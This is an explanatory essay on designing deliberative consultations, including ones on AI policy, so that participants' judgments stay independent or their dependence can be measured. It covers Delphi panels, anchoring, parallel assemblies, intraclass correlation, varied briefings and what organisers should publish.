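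## Designs that keep judgments independent or measure their dependence

Almost anything else an organiser gives every table also influences them all, and no design removes every source of correlation. Each design below deals with one source, but takes extra time or money, or withholds information that participants could have used.

### Keeping people from following one another

The easiest way to protect independent judgment is to have everyone record an answer privately before anyone speaks. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote their judgments down first made about a quarter as many errors as those who didn't. Recording answers first also gives the organiser a set of answers that discussion hasn't influenced.

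The worry is that people will then defend whatever they wrote. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, had 122 students in Geneva discuss political rights for foreign residents, in 12 groups with three kinds of opening. The last column shows how much further in favour a student moved for each point by which the rest of the group had started out more favourable:

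| How the moderator opened | Average change on a 0–10 scale | Movement per point of group opinion |
|---|---|---|
| State a position and justify it | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| Discuss values and facts, take a position after 40 minutes | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| Only introduce yourself | 1.83 | 1.14 |

Only the last figure was clearly above zero. Students who only introduced themselves changed their minds most, followed the group most, and were the only ones who didn't learn any facts. Each opening was tried in four groups, so the numbers are rough, but stating a position first seems to have reduced both the group's influence and how much opinions changed.

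Those students stated their positions aloud, but writing privately seems to leave people more flexible. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues had 1,173 Americans rate a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and later discuss it by text in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes writing about their view and how an opponent might reason, some answered questions from a chatbot, and some watched an unrelated video. Over the whole session, the writers' ratings moved by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale and the video watchers' by 0.79. Writing made opinions slightly more extreme before the discussion, but the discussion then narrowed the range of opinion within groups in all three conditions.

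Even among the video watchers, 17.4% changed their rating before any discussion. Similarly, people in the kidney study sometimes switched answers between sessions for no apparent reason.

A secret ballot at the end protects people like Martin, who privately disagrees but won't say so. There is little evidence that it changes results. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (2010) reports an experiment in which 135 Finns discussed whether to build a sixth nuclear power plant. Some groups decided by secret ballot and others had to write a common statement. The two kinds of group did not differ systematically in opinion change or in signs of social pressure, and people who wrote a common statement learned more. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. An organiser can get both the protection and the learning by having members write a text together and then vote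 on it in secret.

Online, organisers can do the equivalent by hiding running totals until voting closes. The best evidence for this is the parallel-worlds music experiment, in which visible download counts made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Organisers should also avoid sorting proposals by popularity, which reveals much the same information. Without the totals, participants can't enjoy seeing how they compare with others, and some may lose interest.

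The *nominal group technique* builds private thinking into a meeting. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list its four stages:

1. Members think of ideas alone.
2. They present their ideas in turn.
3. The group discusses the ideas to clarify them.
4. Members vote to rank them.

Using this method in Snohomish would have meant filling in cards before anyone looked at the walls. This first stage stops an early idea from crowding out the rest, but members still hear who proposed what before they vote, which can influence them. A facilitator can remove most of that influence by collecting the cards and reading them out without names. The process is slow and suits a group of ten better than an online crowd.

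### Delphi and the purpose of its feedback

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, replaces a meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires. After each round, the organiser sends participants a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with comments, and they answer again. Participants don't know who gave which answer, so a person's rank and confidence have little influence on the others.

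Participants still learn what the majority thinks, and organisers intend this to influence them. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers choosing which outcomes trials should measure, describes feedback as the mechanism for increasing consensus. Therefore, only the first round gives independent answers. Agreement in the last round shows what people settle on after learning what the others think.

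It is hard to tell from changes in answers alone how strongly the feedback influences participants. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* analysed two online panels that also held a discussion. Participants moved towards the group's median in 28% of cases and away from it in 19%. Some of that difference would arise without any influence, because a person whose first answer is at the end of the scale can only move inwards if they change it.

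Randomising the feedback participants see gives a better test of its influence. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) did this with patients and health professionals who were rating which outcomes or facts mattered most in three kinds of surgery. As with values for AI, there was no correct list. In the second round, half the participants saw ratings from their own group only, and half saw patients' and professionals' ratings separately. Patients and professionals then agreed on 65% to 82% of items when they had seen only their own group's ratings, and on 74% to 94% when they had seen both groups'. So the measured consensus depended partly on which ratings the organisers showed them.

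Between 3% and 22% of items passed the 70% threshold under one kind of feedback but not the other. Chance explains some of this, since some groups had fewer than 40 people and an item near the threshold could easily land on either side. Ratings also became less spread out under both kinds of feedback, but nobody answered twice without feedback. Answering twice may itself have caused part of the drop in spread, as it did in the control groups that Goyal and colleagues studied.

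Giving participants relevant facts may help more than giving them more detailed tallies of the group's answers. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970), Dalkey, Brown and Cochran asked general-knowledge questions and varied the feedback. Adding a relevant fact improved accuracy, but giving finer detail about the group's answers didn't. Delphi's main practical drawback is the time it takes. Gattrell and colleagues used it to write their own guideline, and of the 72 experts who agreed to take part, 51 completed the third round about four months after the first began.

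### Varying anchors instead of removing them

An organiser can't remove every anchor from a questionnaire, because something has to come first. But if different people get different anchors, the effects of those anchors partly cancel and the organiser can measure them.

Question order is the easiest to vary. Suppose whichever of 20 proposals comes first gains five percentage points of support. In a fixed order, one proposal gets all five points. In a random order, each proposal gains about a quarter of a point, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But a random order can be confusing. Gattrell and colleagues kept their items in the order they would appear in a scientific article because they thought shuffling would make the list harder to follow. An organiser with a similar problem could keep related questions together and shuffle the blocks.

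Varying a number lets the organiser estimate how strongly it pulls. Take the three people who think a county should stop using an AI system if its error rate exceeds 5%, 10% and 20%, and who give 30% weight to the organiser's opening figure. Their average answer is 12.7% if that figure is 15%, and 8.5% if it is 1%. An organiser who gave these figures to two random halves of a large sample would see a gap of 4.2 points. Dividing by the 14 points between the two figures gives the weight on the anchor:

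4.2 / 14 = 0.3

The organiser can then calculate the average answer without an anchor as (12.7 − 0.3 × 15) / 0.7, or 11.7%, which matches the average of the three people's own views. This works only if the pull is proportional and equally strong for both figures. Real people may ignore a figure they find absurd.

Seed statements need a similar split. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project could have run four separate Polis conversations with 250 people each, two starting from one set of seeds and two from another. Conversations with the same seeds would have differed by chance and because of what early participants happened to write. If conversations with different seeds had differed more than those with the same seeds, that would have shown that the seeds mattered. But each statement would have received far fewer votes, and nobody would have voted on ideas from the other three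 conversations. A fresh sample could have voted on the combined list afterwards, but that would have required recruiting more people.

### Parallel assemblies

One forceful member or a session that goes badly can distort the result of even a well-designed assembly. Running several assemblies that have no contact with each other shows how much the results depend on such accidents. It also yields more information from the same number of people. If members' answers have a correlation of 0.1 within an assembly and none across assemblies, one assembly of 100 people provides about as much information as nine independent people, and four assemblies of 25 provide about as much as 29.

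Separate tables in one assembly are only partly independent. Barrett, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Echo Chamber*, explain that organisers reshuffle the tables in each round, so members meet more and more of the others. An argument or a mood can then spread through the whole room. By the final vote, the tables might not differ at all, so comparing them might not reveal that the whole assembly had moved together.

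Barrett and colleagues simulated such assemblies, and their results held up when they changed the order of the expert speakers or how members were assigned to tables. That would make parallel assemblies less necessary, but they chose a model in which members converge on a single opinion, so the simulation can't show how often two real assemblies would reach different conclusions.

Smaller assemblies are also more likely to leave out small groups entirely. A group that makes up 2% of the population has a 60% chance of being absent from a random panel of 25, compared with 13% for a panel of 100. If deaf residents are missing from three of four panels discussing an automated phone line, those three may agree because none of them heard the most important objection. Each assembly also needs its own venue and facilitators. Having the same experts address all four saves money but exposes the assemblies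 to the same influence.

### What differences between rooms can reveal

Most organisers can afford only one event, but they can still measure dependence if they assign people to discussion rooms at random. The expected intraclass correlation is then zero before the discussion, so any later excess over chance comes from what happened in the rooms. Medical researchers face the same problem when they treat patients in groups. NIH's *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials* explains that the correlation may be negligible at first and develop as participants interact.

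Suppose 500 people in 50 rooms of 10 rate a proposal from 0 to 10 after discussing it. Let W be the average variance within rooms and B the variance of the room averages multiplied by 10, the number of people in a room. Then:

intraclass correlation = (B − W) / (B + 9W)

If W is 5.6, chance alone would give the room averages a standard deviation of √(5.6/10), or 0.75. If the actual standard deviation is 1.09, B is 11.9 and the intraclass correlation is about 0.10. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9, so the 500 people count as about 263 independent answers. If half of them backed the proposal in a yes-or-no vote with the same correlation, the margin of error would be 6.0 percentage points instead of 4.4.

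With 50 rooms, the estimate of 0.10 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17, which puts the effective sample size between about 200 and 400. Chance alone would usually produce an estimate between −0.04 and 0.04, so 50 rooms are enough to rule it out. With ten rooms, chance could easily produce 0.10, so an organiser of a small event who finds no significant correlation shouldn't assume there is none. NIH warns researchers against ignoring the grouping for this reason.

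The benchmark of zero applies only when people are assigned to rooms purely at random. Li and colleagues tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in every group. This makes the group averages more alike than chance would, so the expected correlation starts below zero. The organiser can find the right benchmark by using a computer to reassign people to rooms thousands of times under the same rule and calculate the correlation each time.

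A strong argument and a dominant speaker can both raise the correlation between people's answers, so it can rise even when the answers become more accurate, as in the experiment by Navajas and colleagues. To separate the two causes, the organiser could write out the arguments from the groups whose answers changed most and show them to new people, without names or vote counts. If the new people's answers also change, the argument probably caused the original change. If they don't, the speaker or the majority is a more likely explanation, although an argument can also be less persuasive in writing.

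Comparing rooms also can't reveal an influence that all of them shared. NIH describes the extreme case, in which a single therapist treats everyone in a trial and researchers can't separate the effect of the treatment from the therapist's charm. A consultation that uses one briefing and one panel of experts for every room has the same problem.

### Adding a second briefing

To detect the influence of a briefing, the organiser has to vary it. Suppose two teams each write a briefing to the same instructions, and the organiser gives version A to 25 randomly chosen rooms and version B to the other 25. Each version is read by 250 people, whose answers are worth about 132 independent ones if the intraclass correlation within each version is 0.10. (A correlation calculated across all 50 rooms would include the effect of the briefings as well as that of the rooms.) After the discussion, 72% of those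 who read version A back a rule, compared with 58% of those who read version B.

The gap is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the briefings caused it, either directly or by changing what people said to each other. A questionnaire after the reading but before the discussion would help separate these two effects.

The gap doesn't show which version is better. If version B mentions a real drawback that version A left out, the 58% is probably closer to what people would think after full consideration. If both versions contain the same facts and differ only in emphasis, neither result better represents the public's view. The organiser should then report both figures, because an average of 65% would hide how much the answers depended on the writing.

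A rough calculation puts the standard deviation between briefings at nine points. The gap of 14 points has a standard error of 5.8, so the variance between briefings is about (14² − 5.8²)/2, or 81. If an event used a single briefing, its result would vary by about nine points depending on who wrote the briefing, in addition to the three points or so from sampling 500 people in rooms. The event would estimate the average result across briefings of this kind about as precisely as 25 independent answers would, not 263. Two briefings are far too few to estimate the variation between briefings reliably, but the example shows why an organiser might do better to pay for a second briefing than for another 500 people.

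If the gap had been only three points, the true difference could be anywhere from about −9 to 15 points. Both briefings might also leave out the same drawback, especially if the same reviewers checked them.

The organiser can vary the experts in the same event. For each briefing, half the rooms can question one panel and half another, so that the comparisons between briefings and between panels both still use all 500 people. The organiser should spread moderators evenly across the versions, so that a persuasive moderator doesn't make one briefing look more persuasive than it is. Some participants may get a worse briefing than others, but giving everyone the other version after the final questionnaire, and then asking the questions again, would partly make up for this.

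### Surprisingly popular answers

Organisers can also ask people to predict how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use these predictions to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state. The few who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered.

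Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes given that it isn't. People know these percentages but not which case is real, and at first they consider the two equally likely. Someone inclined to say yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predicts that 78% will say yes. Someone inclined to say no puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say yes. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 27%, so the method correctly picks "no".

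Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On artwork prices, the method corrected the kind of correlated error that shared evidence causes. Everyone knows that few paintings sell for over $30,000, so each person lowers their estimate, and a majority vote then counts that knowledge once for every voter. When a painting was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time.

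Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for judgments that nobody can verify, including artistic merit and the likely effects of policies. It fits values less well because it assumes two possible states of the world, with "yes" more popular in the one where "yes" is correct. Whether Philadelphia is the capital affects how many people say it is, but it is hard to see what fact would similarly affect answers about whether chatbots ought to alert a relative. Later extensions, such as *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), which applies the idea to rankings, also assume that there is a true answer.

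The surprisingly popular method can get public opinion wrong when it is applied to values. If 70% of people back a disclosure rule but expect 85% to back it, the method selects "no" because opposition is more common than people predicted. This shows only that people overestimated support for the rule, perhaps because opponents keep quiet. An organiser would want to know that, but it isn't a reason to reject the rule.

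People should predict the vote before any discussion, since hearing the others' opinions leaves little difference between the predicted and actual votes. Someone who wants "yes" to win can also lie by predicting a low vote for it, so Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions on controversial topics. In a consultation on AI, the method would be most useful for factual questions that the value judgment depends on, such as how often alerts to relatives save lives.

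### What maximum independence would cost

An organiser could make answers almost fully independent by asking strangers one question each and never letting them meet, but this would often be a mistake because people who only vote can't share what they know. For example, a nurse who knows how families respond to alerts and a man who has been reported in error could each tell the other something useful.

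Correlated judgments can be worth accepting if discussion brings people closer to their considered views. Suppose 60% of the public would back a rule after full consideration, but only 45% do when asked without preparation. A survey of 500 independent people would typically miss the 60% by about 15 points, nearly all of it due to the gap between quick and considered opinion. If discussion brings the expected figure to 55%, the 500 people in 50 rooms would typically miss by about six points, even though their answers are only as informative as those of 263 independent people. But discussion could also take people further from their considered views.

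People who never meet also can't explain their reasons to one another. Someone who opposes a rule and loses a vote among strangers learns only that she was outnumbered. In a discussion, she can hear the reasons for the rule, and the others have to answer her objections.

People asked separately also can't invent a better option. They might split evenly on whether a chatbot should alert a relative when a user talks about suicide. If they met to discuss it, someone might suggest letting users choose a contact when they sign up, and most people on both sides might accept that. A questionnaire written beforehand would have recorded only the split. The new option is just as valuable even though everyone in the group heard it from the same person, but the organiser needs to ask people outside the group to find out how widely others would accept it.

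### Answer, discuss, answer again

Asking for private answers both before and after the discussion keeps most of the benefits of each approach. *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, calls this "estimate-talk-estimate" and warns that the loudest person may still have too much influence on the talk in the middle. For a consultation on AI, the full sequence could be:

1. Participants answer privately when they join, before they read anything.
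2. They read one of the briefings and answer again, with a sentence giving their main reason.
3. They discuss the issue in randomly assigned rooms. The moderator starts by reading out the written reasons without names.
4. They answer the same questions privately. If the event has to produce joint recommendations, they also vote on them in secret.
5. They answer once more a few weeks later.

A control group fills in the same questionnaires without attending, to allow for the effect of being asked repeatedly. The second set of answers helps separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the discussion. The last questionnaire helps identify people who went along with the group for a weekend and then changed back.

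An organiser who collects answers at every stage can measure both initial and considered opinion. This takes up to four questionnaires, which will tire some participants and make others drop out, so it makes sense to repeat only the few most important questions.

### What to publish

Medical researchers already have a standard for reporting consensus, the 35-point ACCORD checklist by Gattrell and colleagues. It asks organisers to report how they defined consensus, whether people answered alone or in a group, who was anonymous to whom, what feedback participants received, which items they changed or removed, and what role the funder played. Gattrell and colleagues wrote it for health research, but *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests that social scientists may find it useful too.

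The checklist has no item for answers from before the discussion or for differences between groups, which outsiders would need to judge how independent the final answers were. An organiser of a consultation on AI should therefore also publish:

- the full distribution of answers at every stage, including "no opinion", and the same figures for the control group;
- how people were assigned to rooms, how many dropped out, and what the dropouts had answered before they left;
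- the average and spread of answers in each room, with the intraclass correlation and its margin of error;
- every briefing, seed statement and set of instructions, with results for each version;
- the order in which people saw the questions, and any totals or summaries they saw while they could still change their answers;
- the proposals that failed or that moderators removed, with their votes and the reasons for removing them.

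The organiser should set and publish the rating scale and the threshold for consensus before the event. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three rating scales in which the five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. An organiser who chose the scale or the threshold after seeing the answers could report a consensus when the panel was divided.

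Publishing individual answers, with codes for each person's room, moderator and briefing, would let outsiders repeat all these calculations. In a room of ten, though, participants might recognise one another from an age and an unusual set of answers. The organiser could publish only room averages and give researchers the individual answers under a confidentiality agreement. The organiser should explain this to participants before they answer, or the fear of being identified could bring back the pressure to conform that private questionnaires are meant to remove.

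*ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice* warns that groups may present a decision as unanimous when some members disagree. Gattrell and colleagues reported an awkward result openly. An item on patient and public involvement reached 76% agreement in their panel's final round, short of the required 80%, but the steering committee put it back in the checklist. They published the votes from all three rounds, some of the panel's objections and the committee's reasons, so readers who disagree with the decision have evidence to challenge it.
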